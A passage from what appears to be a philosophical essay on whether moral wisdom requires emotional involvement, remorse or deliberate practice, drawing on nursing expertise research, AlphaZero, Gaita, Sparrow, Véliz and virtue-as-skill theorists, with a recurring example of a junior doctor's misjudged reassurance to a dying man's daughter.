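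Her answer was much wiser than the junior doctor's, and she probably couldn't have given it without paying close attention to the man and his family. So the story is good evidence that involvement helps an expert act well, but it's harder to tell whether involvement made her an expert.

A struggling nurse may withdraw from her patients because she keeps failing them, so that her lack of skill causes the detachment. A skilled nurse may find it easier to get close to families because she is less afraid of saying something stupid. Understaffing could also cause both detachment and slow learning, since a nurse with too many patients has no time to get to know them or think about what she did. Group interviews can't easily separate these explanations. Nurses may sincerely believe that caring made them better, but they can't know how they would have turned out if they had cared less.

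The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because Benner and colleagues define clinical judgment partly as responding to patients "in concerned and involved ways". A detached nurse would have had trouble showing good judgment by that definition, however well her patients did. The supervisors who chose the experts may also have valued warmth. Both Dreyfus brothers were investigators on the study from the proposal stage, so it was not an independent test of their model.

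The most useful comparison is between the 44 experts and the 26 other experienced nurses. The nurses' supervisors evidently didn't think five years on the job was enough to make someone an expert. But to find out whether involvement made the difference, researchers would have to measure new nurses' involvement at the start, follow them for years, and have someone who didn't know their involvement scores judge their work.

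Benner and colleagues also describe involvement as a skill that nurses learn, which makes their claim more complicated than a contrast between warm and cold nurses. The skill includes knowing how close to get to a family. On this view, a nurse can be too involved, and among the things she learns from experience is how to handle her feelings.

### Gobet and Chassy's alternative

The psychologists Gobet and Chassy, in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* (2008), agree that expert nurses have real intuitions and that emotions accompany them. They also credit Benner with taking emotion seriously when most researchers on expertise did not. But they think the evidence for her stages of expertise is weak. Her team sorted nurses by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, neither of which is a reliable measure of expertise. Her team also relied on interviews,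 which are an odd way to study knowledge that experts supposedly can't put into words, and which don't show how often a nurse's intuitions are wrong.

Gobet and Chassy are also unconvinced by a demonstration that the Dreyfus brothers liked to cite. They had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers while playing at five seconds a move, and he still outplayed a slightly weaker master. The brothers took this to show that experts hardly need to calculate moves. But Gobet and Chassy point out that people played substantially worse in better-controlled experiments with similar distractions.

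In their own theory, experts have the same mental limits as everyone else, including a visual short-term memory that holds about four items. Experts do better because each item holds more. With practice, a chess player learns to see several pieces as one pattern, or chunk. Common patterns grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. A player can fill a slot in about a quarter of a second, whereas storing a chunk takes about eight seconds.

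Experts also link patterns to actions. A chess player who sees an open line thinks of putting a rook on it, and a nurse who sees a certain shade of skin knows to step in. The pattern brings the action to mind before the expert has reasoned about it, which is why it feels like intuition. Experts can then reason about the action too, and Gobet and Chassy think they do this much more than the Dreyfus brothers allow.

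The original theory did not include emotion. In Gobet and Chassy's version, patterns become linked to emotional responses during practice, and the feelings return when people recognize those patterns again. The nurse might feel uneasy at the sight of the skin before she knows why. In this account, emotion influences how she uses what she has learned, but expertise doesn't require it.

Gobet and Chassy's theory has better support than Benner's in chess, where a computer program based on it reproduces many details of how players look at positions and remember them. It has less support in nursing. They offer no experiments on nurses, and they admit it is far from obvious that a theory developed for chess and science will work where relationships and emotions matter much more. They also leave open how far caring improves intuition by directing attention and increasing motivation. This would be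 a benefit, but a more modest one than the brothers had in mind.

Rousse and Dreyfus complain that Gobet and other critics have caricatured the model. They say that in the model experts may deliberate, but don't need to when things are going normally. That may be a fair defence of the model's account of experts, but it doesn't help to show that learners need to feel their successes and failures.

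### AlphaZero

Haugeland's remark seemed safe because even strong chess programs did not appear to learn as people do. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 used knowledge that people had built into it and examined enormous numbers of positions. It calculated extremely fast, but was still a novice under the Dreyfus model.

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is harder to dismiss. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no advice about strategy, and it began by playing against itself more or less at random. Its neural network took in a position and estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. The program then searched ahead along the promising lines and chose a move. After each game, the training algorithm adjusted the network so that its predictions of the winner came closer to the actual result, and its estimates of which moves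 were promising came closer to what the search had favoured.

Within a day, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than any human player. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it relied heavily on its ability to pick out the moves worth considering. It still calculated far more than a grandmaster does. But the Dreyfus brothers said learners develop the ability to recognize what matters in a position only through emotional involvement, and nobody has identified any feeling in AlphaZero.

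Much of what the Dreyfus brothers said about the step after competence applies to AlphaZero. It had no rules specifying which features of a position mattered. It made its own choices, and the results changed which features affected its later choices. Its training also included something like replaying, since the algorithm went back over positions from finished games. Joy and remorse were supposed to strengthen the perspectives that worked and weaken those that failed, but in AlphaZero adjustments to the network's parameters had the same effect. In *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus (2014) later described the requirement in less emotional terms, writing that expert intuition develops in talented people through long experience "accompanied by an awareness of the quality of each performance". Awareness of quality could simply mean good feedback.

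Hubert had doubted that a neural network could get this far. In the 1995 interview he imagined training one on 50,000 chess positions, each paired with the right move. To handle a new position, the network would have to see the same similarities to old positions that people see. He thought that people see those similarities because of their brains, bodies and emotions, so a network without a body would learn the right things only by luck. He was wrong about chess, but his worry is more serious for conversations with frightened relatives, where what makes two cases alike depends on what people need and fear.

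AlphaZero therefore refutes the claim that no learner can go beyond competence without emotional involvement, but it doesn't refute the same claim about people. People can't play millions of games in a day, and they get bored. A person who doesn't care about chess will probably give up long before becoming a master. Feeling may well be how people keep going and decide what to remember.

### No checkmate in ethics

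A defender of the brothers can reply that AlphaZero had an advantage no moral learner has, because the rules of chess settle whether each game is a win, a loss or a draw. Hubert told his interviewers that the lack of any such test in ethics had bothered him until he saw that people either regret what they did or feel good about it. So in ethics, regret both drives the learning and signals to the learner that something went wrong.

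AlphaZero's developers specified in advance that the goal was checkmate, but nobody can specify the goal of the conversation in the corridor that way. To see the doctor's words as a failure, someone has to think it matters that the daughter went home without knowing her father might die.

Hubert gave an example of how feelings can determine what people learn. Someone who enjoyed skidding around curves would never become a good driver, though he might become a good stunt driver. He could have the same car as other drivers and the same information about every skid, and still learn a different skill because he liked what they feared. This is the brothers' best argument, and AlphaZero's success doesn't weaken it. A narrower version of their claim still holds. Experience can't teach someone to act well unless something determines what counts as acting well, and in people, feelings largely determine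 that.

But regret is an unreliable sign of a bad decision. If the old man had lived, the doctor would have felt pleased, and by the brothers' account that would have made her more likely to reassure the next family too early. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that the learner must feel the "socially appropriate" satisfaction or regret, which makes her judgment only as good as the society that shaped her feelings. The interviewers raised the case of doctors whose training leads them to undervalue the lives of disabled people. Such doctors could make bad decisions for years without regretting them. Hubert blamed the way medical schools teach students to weigh costs and benefits, and said that nurses who live with patients in a caring way reach more humane conclusions. He may have been right, but then the doctors need someone else's judgment to correct their feelings.

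The brothers also hold that expert performance in ethics is whatever accepted ethical experts do and approve of, which they admit is circular, though not viciously so. If they are right, the experts' approval could mark success in ethics as checkmate does in chess. A consultant who has sat with hundreds of families could listen to what the junior doctor said and tell her that it was too hopeful. Developers can similarly train a language model by having experienced people score its answers. Somebody has to care about the daughter for the scores to be any good, but it isn't obvious that the learner has to.

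The defender might answer that the doctor needs a standard of her own because the consultant won't always be there. She does, but she might learn it from the consultant's comments. AlphaZero learned to estimate who was winning long before the end of a game, and a learner with enough scored conversations might likewise learn to anticipate what the consultant would say. Cases unlike any the consultant has judged are harder. A doctor who cares about the daughter has a reason to keep looking for what would help her, while a learner that only predicts the consultant's verdict may have to rely on resemblance to earlier cases.

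## The claim that moral wisdom requires a life in which one can feel remorse

Suppose a learner could always predict what the consultant would say to a family, even in cases unlike any she had judged. Like AlphaZero, it would be a counterexample to the Dreyfus brothers' claim. But the philosopher Raimond Gaita would still deny that it was wise. In his view, moral understanding partly consists in responses such as remorse, so no training could give that understanding to a learner incapable of such responses.

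### Gaita on remorse

Gaita (2004), in *Good and Evil*, describes remorse as a pained and bewildered realization of what it means to have wronged someone. People more often think of it as a painful feeling that follows the realization and helps to prevent them from doing wrong again. One of Gaita's examples is a Dutchwoman who was sheltering three Jews while she took part in a plot to kill Hitler. She told them to leave because the plot would have collapsed if anyone had found them, and within days the Nazis had murdered all three. She said she hated Hitler most of all for making a murderess of her.

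*The Moral Philosophy of Raimond Gaita and Some Questions of Method* (Wynn, 2009) describes Gaita as treating emotions as forms of thought. The junior doctor's case shows what that could mean. From the chart, she learns only that her forecast was wrong. She feels remorse in Gaita's sense when she takes in that, because of her forecast, this particular woman was at home while her father died. If the feeling and the insight are the same event, it makes no sense to ask whether the doctor could have had the insight without the pain.

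Not all distress about having done wrong is remorse. Pihlström (2011), in *Guilt*, discusses the worry that guilt can in the end concern only the guilty person, and a doctor can become so absorbed in the thought that she is a terrible doctor that she forgets the daughter. Gaita treats self-absorption and self-pity as corruptions of remorse. He adds in *The irreducible humanity of others* that remorse is the only kind of suffering that people can't ease by knowing that others are in the same position. On this view, a doctor who cheers up when she hears that her colleagues have made the same mistake must have been feeling something other than remorse.

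Gaita also says that there are no moral whizz-kids, but his reason differs from Aristotle's. Aristotle says that young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because they lack experience. Gaita would call that reason accidental, since a being that took in cases faster would become wise sooner. He thinks that wisdom necessarily takes time, and that not even God could put it into someone's head in a flash, because it depends on a person's truthful acceptance of her own past.

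One way to test this is to imagine an atom-for-atom copy of the consultant, made overnight, with all her memories. The copy has never sat with a family, but if the daughter met it in the corridor the next morning, she would hear the same words, in the same tone, as she would from the consultant. Gaita can deny that the copy is wise, since the past it remembers isn't its own, but then the wisdom it lacks would make no difference to how well it treated the daughter that morning.

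Gaita thinks people can learn from more than their own wrongs. One of the experiences that taught him most came while he was working on a psychiatric ward as a young man. Many of the patients had lived there for twenty years or more, and their families had abandoned them. Seeing a nun treat them without any condescension convinced him that they were fully his equals. He learned this without having wronged anyone. So his view requires a learner who can feel remorse, but not one who has already done something terrible. Like Aristotle's requirement that the wise be good, this leaves largely open what consequences a learner must face in training. Giving a machine something to lose, as some researchers propose, would not satisfy him unless the machine could also feel remorse.

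The blog post *Gaita 3* (2023) complains that Gaita ends up with fairly bald assertions about why some people have moral understanding and others don't. That seems fair. Experiments can't settle what moral understanding is, so his view depends heavily on whether his examples persuade people. Some readers will find them moving without accepting the conclusion.

### Adam's father, a mortgage and a car

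Robert Sparrow, who attended Gaita's seminars in Melbourne, turned these ideas into an argument about machines. He imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Zack, a philosopher, left no instructions. He argued that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, but often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of experts. Adam does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

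Sparrow compares Adam with Brian and Charles. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of paying off a mortgage. Charles takes a noisy car to a garage that a friend recommends and follows the engineer's advice without further thought. Brian and Charles seem sensible, while Adam seems shallow. If the advice turns out to be wrong, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they made a reasonable choice, but Adam can't blame the app for what he did to his father. This fits a test that *Raimond Gaita and the Understanding of Morality* attributes to Gaita, under which a situation is a moral problem only if remorse over it would make sense. Brian might be annoyed with himself over an expensive loan, but it would be odd for him to feel remorse.

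The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone with the right skills can solve a mathematical or engineering problem for someone else, because the same considerations apply whoever does the reasoning.
2. A moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. She can ask for advice, but she can't hand over the decision, and any remorse she feels later will be about what she decided.
3. So a being makes moral decisions of its own only if it makes sense to imagine it feeling remorse for them.
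4. That makes sense only if people could tell its remorse from a pretence, which they do with each other through faces, voices, bodies and a shared life.
5. Machines have nothing of the kind, so they make no moral decisions of their own. Their designers and users make those decisions.
6. The force of moral advice also depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it. Sparrow points out that the same sentiment can be profound when an admirable person expresses it and banal on a tea towel, and that there is little evidence that teachers of ethics behave better than anyone else.
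7. A machine hasn't led a life, so its advice has no more authority than advice in a book.

An obvious objection is that Charles might also feel remorse if the garage missed a brake fault and he ran someone over. Sparrow replies, rightly it seems, that the decision then had a moral side, which belonged to Charles all along.

Adam's story supports only part of the argument. He would seem just as shallow if he had phoned a real panel of ethicists, done what they said and slept as well. His mistake is to stop thinking about his father, which would be wrong whoever had given him the answer. So the story is good evidence that the decision is Adam's, but it doesn't show that the app gave him bad advice or that a human adviser would have given him better advice.

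The claim about faces and bodies is the most doubtful. People write for years to friends they have never seen, and come to trust or doubt their apologies. Sparrow could answer that these people still know the friend has a face and a life. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, call this a conceptual claim about how words like "remorse" work, and admit that it is controversial. It concerns what people could ever have grounds to say about a machine. Someone will reject the claim if they think a machine might feel remorse without any way of showing it. Sparrow will reply that it isn't clear what that person means.

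### Sentience and vulnerability

In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on faces. She imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but feel nothing. She argues that they wouldn't be moral agents, because a being has to value something to act for a moral reason, and she thinks only sentient beings, which can feel pleasure and pain, can value anything. If someone asks a zombie to stop stepping on their foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. But it has never felt pain, so it's unclear whether it moves for that reason.

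Véliz accepts that people can understand kinds of pain they have never felt, since someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour. Her view is also consistent with the finding that people born unable to feel physical pain judged other people's pain fairly well, because they can suffer in other ways. Her requirement is therefore much weaker than a history of painful mistakes. A learner could meet it through ordinary pleasure and pain, such as enjoying a warm bath and stubbing a toe, even if it had nothing to lose in any moral decision it practised on.

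Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, connect consequences more closely with learning. They treat responsible agency as a skill that people have to keep up, more like mountain biking than like a fixed trait such as lactose intolerance. People keep it up by reacting to each other. The person harmed is indignant, the person who did the harm is ashamed, and the shame makes her more careful next time. This works only if each is vulnerable to being hurt by how the other acts or responds.

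They describe a clinician whose mistaken diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. She may never find out why she missed the right diagnosis, but she and the patient both know she has to answer for the mistake, and the patient's sense of betrayal may make her more discerning. They compare this clinician with an automated system that makes the same mistake, while a professional who never meets patients checks a sample of its results. That professional is part of a team, and it isn't clear that anyone on the team owes this patient an answer.

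Another of their examples shows the difference between answerability and authorship. Passengers stranded by a cancelled flight may shout at the airline's desk agent, who didn't cancel it and can do almost nothing to help. The agent is vulnerable to their anger but can't learn much from it. Being open to blame seems to teach people something only when the blame concerns what they did or could change.

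This is a plausible account of how people stay responsible, though Vallor and Vierkant argue from such examples and don't measure whether clinicians who face their patients improve faster than those who don't. They think a machine is very unlikely to maintain the skill, because it doesn't understand norms or the reasons behind people's reactions. Whether language models understand these things is a large part of what people disagree about. Vallor and Vierkant also allow that engineers might get machines to mimic moral behaviour reliably, but they would still deny that such machines were moral agents, because the good behaviour would derive from the understanding of the people who design, use and regulate them.

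### Gogoshin's reply

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees that people rely heavily on remorse. They choose differently when they imagine feeling guilty, punish and reform themselves after acting badly, and trust others who show that they can feel remorse. But she suggests that a being might detect that something matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. In people, she says, remorse may be linked to empathy, which may be the root of moral knowledge and motivation. That would explain how human morality works, but it wouldn't show that a machine's morality must work the same way.

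Gogoshin offers this as a possibility and doesn't describe an actual machine that has been moved by anything. Gaita can also reply that caring about someone seems to include minding that one has hurt her. If a doctor who is tender with families learned that her words had kept a daughter from her father's deathbed, and she made a note of it but felt no remorse, most people would begin to doubt her tenderness. If caring does include minding, Gogoshin's being would not be moved in the way that counts.

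The difficulty for Gaita is whether caring about having harmed someone has to be painful. A being might respond to the harm by dropping what it was doing, trying to put things right and acting differently from then on, without feeling pain. A person's lack of pain would be a reason to suspect that she didn't care, but it might be weaker evidence in a very different sort of being, just as a dog's failure to smile doesn't show that it is unhappy.

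Gogoshin also rewrites Adam's story to include Hal, an AI that has spent so much time with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam agonizes over his father and runs out of time. He considers flipping a coin but rejects the idea as flippant. He realizes that he knew his father best and that Hal knows Adam best, so he takes Hal's advice, aware that he will have to live with the decision. Gogoshin expects nobody to criticize him, and she is probably right.

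But this Adam has taken the decision seriously, and that may be why he seems better than the original. Hal also works out only what fits Adam's values. If Adam had spent years resenting his father, Hal might recommend whatever a resentful son would choose, while a good friend would tell him not to decide in that mood. Gogoshin accepts that Hal needs no values of its own, and that a helpful adviser should point out considerations Adam has missed. The case shows that advice can be useful even when the adviser can't feel remorse, but Hal's advice falls well short of wisdom.

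### Authority, responsibility and competence

If Sparrow's premises are true, they might show that a machine lacks moral authority, that nobody can properly hold it responsible, or that its judgments are worse than a person's. But even a person can lack moral authority or full responsibility and still judge well. A man who walked out on his children may give excellent advice about raising them, though nobody wants to hear it from him. A perceptive eight-year-old may see exactly what her grandmother needs, even if she is too young to be held fully responsible for a mistake.

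The premises best support the conclusion about authority. Gaita observes that a scientist who has lost interest in science can still speak about it with authority, but that nobody would seek moral advice from someone morally jaded. He imagines a deeply bitter man who asks for advice from people too weary to respond to his bitterness. They may have thought hard about such matters before, and those thoughts may be relevant, but Gaita says they have nothing to say in this situation. He concludes that, by this standard, a machine never has anything to say. The example also shows that authority has little to do with being right, since the weary advisers' thoughts could be entirely correct.

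People can partly make up for a machine's lack of authority. Sparrow and Flenady discuss a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot can't answer for what it squawks, but someone who has watched it long enough can vouch for it, so others can rely on it. A consultant could do the same for a language model. She might observe its suggestions for a year, pass one on to the junior doctor, and answer for it herself if it turned out badly.

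The premises also rule out machine responsibility if being responsible includes being a fit object of punishment and forgiveness, since a machine that can't suffer or feel remorse is not a fit object of either. Véliz adds that blaming machines would let the people who build and use them escape blame. But *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites the philosopher Christian List for the view that AI systems might be responsible in the way that organizations are. A company can compensate its victims and change its rules even though it can't suffer or feel remorse. Vallor and Vierkant would answer that companies already show what goes wrong when nobody stands in the right relation to the person harmed.

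The premises don't imply that a machine's judgments are worse. A calculator's sums aren't less accurate because it can't be held accountable for them. Véliz's zombie by definition behaves exactly like a person, so the zombie double of a wise consultant would tell the daughter the same thing the consultant would. An argument that a being without remorse judges badly needs a further premise about what that being would miss.

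Véliz argues that algorithms follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and there would always be another exception nobody had thought of. This is a serious objection to written rules, but it applies less directly to a language model that learns from many examples. The score that guides the model's training can also be a poor proxy, for instance if raters prefer the most comforting answer. But people use bad proxies too, such as whether the family smiles, and regret doesn't reliably correct them.

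Another candidate comes from Gaita's point that some thinking is bad without being false. His example is someone who lights a candle for a dog on every anniversary of its death. He thinks this is sentimental, and that no list of factual mistakes about dogs would capture what is wrong with it. He may be right, but readers can spot sentimentality in a letter without knowing who wrote it. If the fault shows in the words, people can correct it in a learner's words without finding out whether the learner has a life in which it can feel remorse.

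Sparrow also argues that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, because nobody could tell a wise one from a foolish one. Perhaps nobody could, if wisdom means sincerity and depth of character. But anyone can distinguish a system that sends the daughter home to sleep from one that tells her the night is uncertain and there is a chair by the bed. Sparrow denies that people can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. They certainly can't do it as neatly as with mortgages, but they can ask relatives months later whether anyone prepared them for what happened.

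Gaita would not accept good results as proof of moral understanding. He considers Polus, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* whom Socrates tries to persuade that it is better to suffer evil than to do it. Gaita thinks that if Polus had found the argument on a blackboard, accepted it and changed his whole life to fit, he still wouldn't understand what Socrates understood, and his deeds would be empty. Someone could accept this demanding idea of moral understanding and still want to know whether this Polus would treat a frightened relative well, which is a question about competence.

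### Advice from an unknown author

Gogoshin uses Sparrow's tea towel example against him. She says she might read a moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there or why, think it over and decide to apply it in her own relationships. Sparrow could accept some of this, because he allows that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, has the same value whoever gives it. But he thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma.

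Suppose the junior doctor finds an unsigned note taped inside her locker. It reads, "Before you tell them how he is, find out whether they're about to go home." The note gives practical advice rather than theory, and it would have helped her more than most lectures. It points her to something she can see for herself, so she doesn't need to trust its author. If she later learned that a language model had written the note, she would have no reason to stop following it.

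Now suppose the note reads, "You will be able to live with this." Those words are evidence as well as comfort when they come from a colleague who made the same mistake and has lived with it for twenty years. They are worth much less from an unknown author, and almost nothing from a machine that has never had to live with anything. Sparrow is right about advice like this, which depends on the speaker's own life.

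So good anonymous advice counts against him, but only where the listener can check it against the situation in front of her. He could still insist that somebody must have stood in such a corridor for the first note to exist. A language model that wrote it would probably have drawn on what doctors and bereaved families had written about similar nights, but it could have done so without having made such a mistake or felt remorse itself.

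## Practical wisdom as a skill built by practice and feedback

From the note in her locker, the doctor would know to find out whether a family was about to go home, but she would still have to learn how to ask without frightening them, and what to say to a daughter who insists on staying although she hasn't slept for two days. She would probably learn this by trying, seeing how it went and trying again, much as people learn the piano. Some philosophers think people acquire virtue in general this way. If so, a learner needs practice and good feedback, but may not need to suffer for mistakes.

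The comparison with skill is ancient. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles teases Socrates for always talking about cobblers, cooks and doctors. Aristotle wrote that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building, but he denied that virtue is a skill. Modern defenders of the comparison disagree about how far it holds.

### Annas on the drive to improve

Julia Annas thinks virtue resembles skills that people can improve for decades, such as playing the piano or building, but not skills like tying shoelaces, where nobody expects further improvement once a child can do it. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, explains that what Annas calls the "drive to aspire" has three parts. The learner wants to understand why her teacher does things a certain way, to act on her own understanding, and to keep improving. A doctor without this drive might memorize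 the consultant's phrases and use them with families they don't suit.

In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, Adams (2015) credits Annas with explaining how habit can produce more than routine. A virtuous person acts intelligently without rethinking every step.

Annas also expects skilled people to be able to justify their decisions by the general principles of their skill. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, doubts that experts can always do this. A chess master may say only that he saw the move was right, and Benner found that nurses with a record of life-saving decisions often couldn't fully explain how they had known what to do. Annas probably asks too much of experts in the moment, though a doctor who can never explain her choices will find it hard to work out where a bad choice went wrong.

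This account does not require the learner to have suffered. Annas (2023) writes that people build virtue by "selective and intelligent habituation", with guidance from those who already have it, and she counts books and films as possible guides. Learners old enough to reflect can ask whether what they learned aims at the good or is merely conventional.

The drive to aspire gives the learner a stake in how well she does. But a pianist can care a great deal about her phrasing while she plays alone, when a wrong note has no consequences for her.

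Dougherty also doubts that the drive to improve is part of any skill. The best builder in the world could lose interest in getting better and still be the best. People may need the drive in order to acquire a skill, but that wouldn't make it part of the skill. If Dougherty is right, something else might serve the same purpose, such as a teacher who keeps setting harder tasks.

### Stichter on goals and correction

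Matt Stichter argues that virtues are skills, and that skills are forms of self-regulation. Stichter (2023) takes this idea from psychologists who study how people set and pursue goals. He describes this process in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*.

The learner starts by choosing something specific to improve, such as finding out what the relative is planning before giving any news. "Be better with families" is too vague to practise. She plans how to work on it, tries it, and looks for feedback on what she got right and wrong. If she isn't improving, she changes how she practises. Once she succeeds, she sets a harder goal.

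At first, a learner gets most of her feedback from other people. But her coach can't always be there, so she has to learn to monitor her own performance. With experience she recognizes familiar situations and acts without stopping to deliberate, which leaves her more attention for whatever is unusual. If she stops practising, she gets worse.

Stichter borrows an example from Rosalind Hursthouse to show how much of acting well is know-how. Two people see a fast river carrying a child away, and both want to save her. One jumps straight in and can't catch up. The other runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, then jumps in. The second person could have learned this from a lifeguard in an afternoon, without first failing to save another child.

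Know-how also includes managing yourself. The philosopher Bob Roberts, whom Stichter discusses, thinks that virtues such as patience are partly techniques for handling your own impulses. The junior doctor, who was tired and glad to have good news for once, could learn to recognize that mood and wait a moment before speaking. Curzer thought that regret gradually brings people's actions into line with what they know is right. On the skill view, a technique might bring about some of that change with much less pain.

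### Swartwood's five abilities

In *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, Jason Swartwood goes further and argues that wisdom itself is an expert skill. On his account, someone understands how to act in some area if she can reliably identify which features of a situation call for which response, and can see how to overcome anything in herself that gets in the way, such as fear. He thinks a wise person has this understanding about how to live, all things considered.

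Swartwood looks at research on experts such as firefighters, who face complicated choices that are hard to carry out, to find out what practical wisdom involves. He concludes that these experts combine five abilities.

- **Intuition:** they often see what to do quickly and without effort.
- **Deliberation:** when intuition gives no answer or a doubtful one, they can work out what to do.
- **Meta-cognition:** they can tell when to trust their intuition and when to stop and think.
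- **Self-regulation:** they know how to manage their surroundings, feelings and motives so that they actually do what they have decided on.
- **Self-cultivation:** they know how to arrange their practice and experience so that the other abilities improve.

Swartwood argues that life as a whole also presents complicated choices that are hard to carry out, so wise people will almost certainly need the same five abilities. This would partly settle the dispute between Annas and Stichter, since wise people would rely on both intuition and reasons. The weakest part of the argument is the step from firefighting to life as a whole. The argument is also about human beings, who need quick intuitions because they think slowly, and a different kind of learner might need different abilities.

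Swartwood gives feelings a role in wisdom. A good firefighter, for example, decides well partly because training has shaped her fear and concern. Swartwood does not list remorse among these feelings. He says people develop wisdom through deliberate practice with feedback, though he admits that researchers still have to work out what kind of practice that would be.

### What deliberate practice requires

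The psychologist Anders Ericsson wanted to know why some people keep improving while others do the same job for twenty years and get no better. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) reviewed earlier research on learning. They found that people improve most when they pay attention, make an effort, and work on a task that suits what they already know. Learners also need immediate, informative feedback and the chance to repeat the same task or similar ones.

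*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) gives a more detailed example from music. A teacher decides what the student should work on next and suggests how to practise it. The student forms an idea of how the piece should sound, plays it, hears where her playing falls short, and tries again. She needs a standard as well as feedback, because she can't correct a phrase unless she can hear that it is wrong.

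Deliberate practice therefore needs a defined task, a standard, feedback and repetition. Stakes only provide a reason to make the effort. People generally find this practice tiring and not much fun, and they do it because they want to get better, though money can also motivate them. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks after their employer offered bonuses. The bonus gave them a reason to try harder but no information about their mistakes. Without adequate feedback, even highly motivated people hardly improve.

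Real consequences can even hinder learning. Ericsson and colleagues point out that mistakes at work are often serious, so people stick to methods they trust and don't try ones that might be better. Work also offers few chances to practise a particular weakness. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face five to fifteen pitches, of which perhaps one or two test his weak spot, whereas in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher he can face several hundred pitches.

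The junior doctor has a similar problem. She can't stop halfway through her conversation with the daughter, ask the consultant how it is going, and start again. She could do all of that if a colleague played the daughter, but she would then need to apply what she learned to the real conversation in the corridor.

The deliberate practice account of skill is a serious challenge to the view that people learn judgment best when they have something to lose. But the evidence for it is much better in some fields than in others. Ericsson's best-known study found that the best violinists at a music academy had practised alone more than weaker students had. This doesn't rule out that promising children choose to practise more.

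Other psychologists later combined 88 studies and found that practice accounted for 14% of the variation in performance across all fields. The figure was 26% in games and 21% in music, but 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson and Harwell reply that many of these studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. When they removed the studies that didn't fit their criteria, the overall figure rose to 29%, or 61% after a correction for imprecise measurement.

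The low figures for the professions are probably weak evidence about deliberate practice, because few professionals practise the way musicians do. But for the same reason, there is little evidence that deliberate practice would improve professional judgment, and these studies didn't measure wisdom. Music teachers also have centuries of experience to draw on and broadly agree about what counts as a wrong note, whereas people who teach doctors how to talk to families have much less experience to draw on and agree much less about what counts as a mistake.

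### Skill without commitment

Critics of the comparison say that people judge skills by results but judge virtues partly by motives. A surgeon who operates only for the money may still be an excellent surgeon, but a man who visits his sick aunt only because he hopes to inherit her house isn't kind, even if she enjoys the visits.

One version of the objection relies on Aristotle's point that a craft aims at a separate product. Stichter answers with an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. People value a ballerina's performance partly because it comes from her skill, and would value it less if she made the same movements by accident. That is a good answer for skills like dancing, but it doesn't deal with motives, because a ballerina who dances only for money may still dance beautifully.

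Aristotle's sculptor can spoil a statue on purpose and still be a fine sculptor, which raises a difficulty for treating practical wisdom as a skill. Skilled people can also stop caring without losing their skill. An expert tennis player who can't be bothered to try today is still an expert, but someone who can't be bothered to be kind today is to that extent less kind.

Stichter (2015) gives two replies in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*. The first is that nobody becomes or remains an expert without years of strong motivation. The second is that people judge performers as well as performances. He borrows the philosopher Gary Watson's observation that someone can be good at tennis without being a good tennis player, because a good tennis player is also committed to the game. Similarly, a surgeon who skilfully performs an unnecessary operation for the fee is a bad doctor.

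Dougherty objects to both replies. Even if people need motivation to acquire a skill, it doesn't follow that the motivation is part of the skill. People can criticize the greedy surgeon for lacking commitment precisely because having the skill didn't make her committed. A retired surgeon may still have the skill without owing medicine any further commitment. Dougherty therefore suggests comparing the virtuous person with someone who fills a role well, such as a good doctor, who has the skill and also cares about medicine for its own sake.

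In *Aristotle and Expertise*, Birondo prefers to include commitment in expertise itself. He imagines a prosecutor whose procedural errors cause a mistrial, so that a war criminal goes free. Learning that she made the errors on purpose would hardly restore people's confidence in her expertise. But Birondo also allows that a drug cartel's hitmen could be experts in his sense, so commitment to a practice need not be commitment to anything good.

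Much of this disagreement is about what the words "skill" and "expertise" should cover. For training, the important point is that a learner can gain the ability without the commitment. A doctor who practises tact to avoid complaints may get better at avoiding them without becoming more committed to treating patients well. Practice can also change what people want, though, and many children who start the piano unwillingly come to love it.

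### Narrow ends and a whole life

The hardest difference to explain on the skill view is that a wise person has to decide what is worth achieving, while a chess player's goal is already set.

Swartwood replies that many experts have to choose between goals too. Firefighters want to put the fire out, keep the public and their colleagues safe, and protect property, and sometimes they can't do all of this at once. Stichter answers that these goals are still fixed. A firefighter has to balance them, but she can be an excellent firefighter without asking whether they are worth pursuing.

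Stichter makes the same point with a tennis player who stops to help at a car crash, knowing she will miss her match. She has judged correctly that lives matter more than tennis, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. Someone might also become an expert in deceptive advertising, which he would give up if he were wise.

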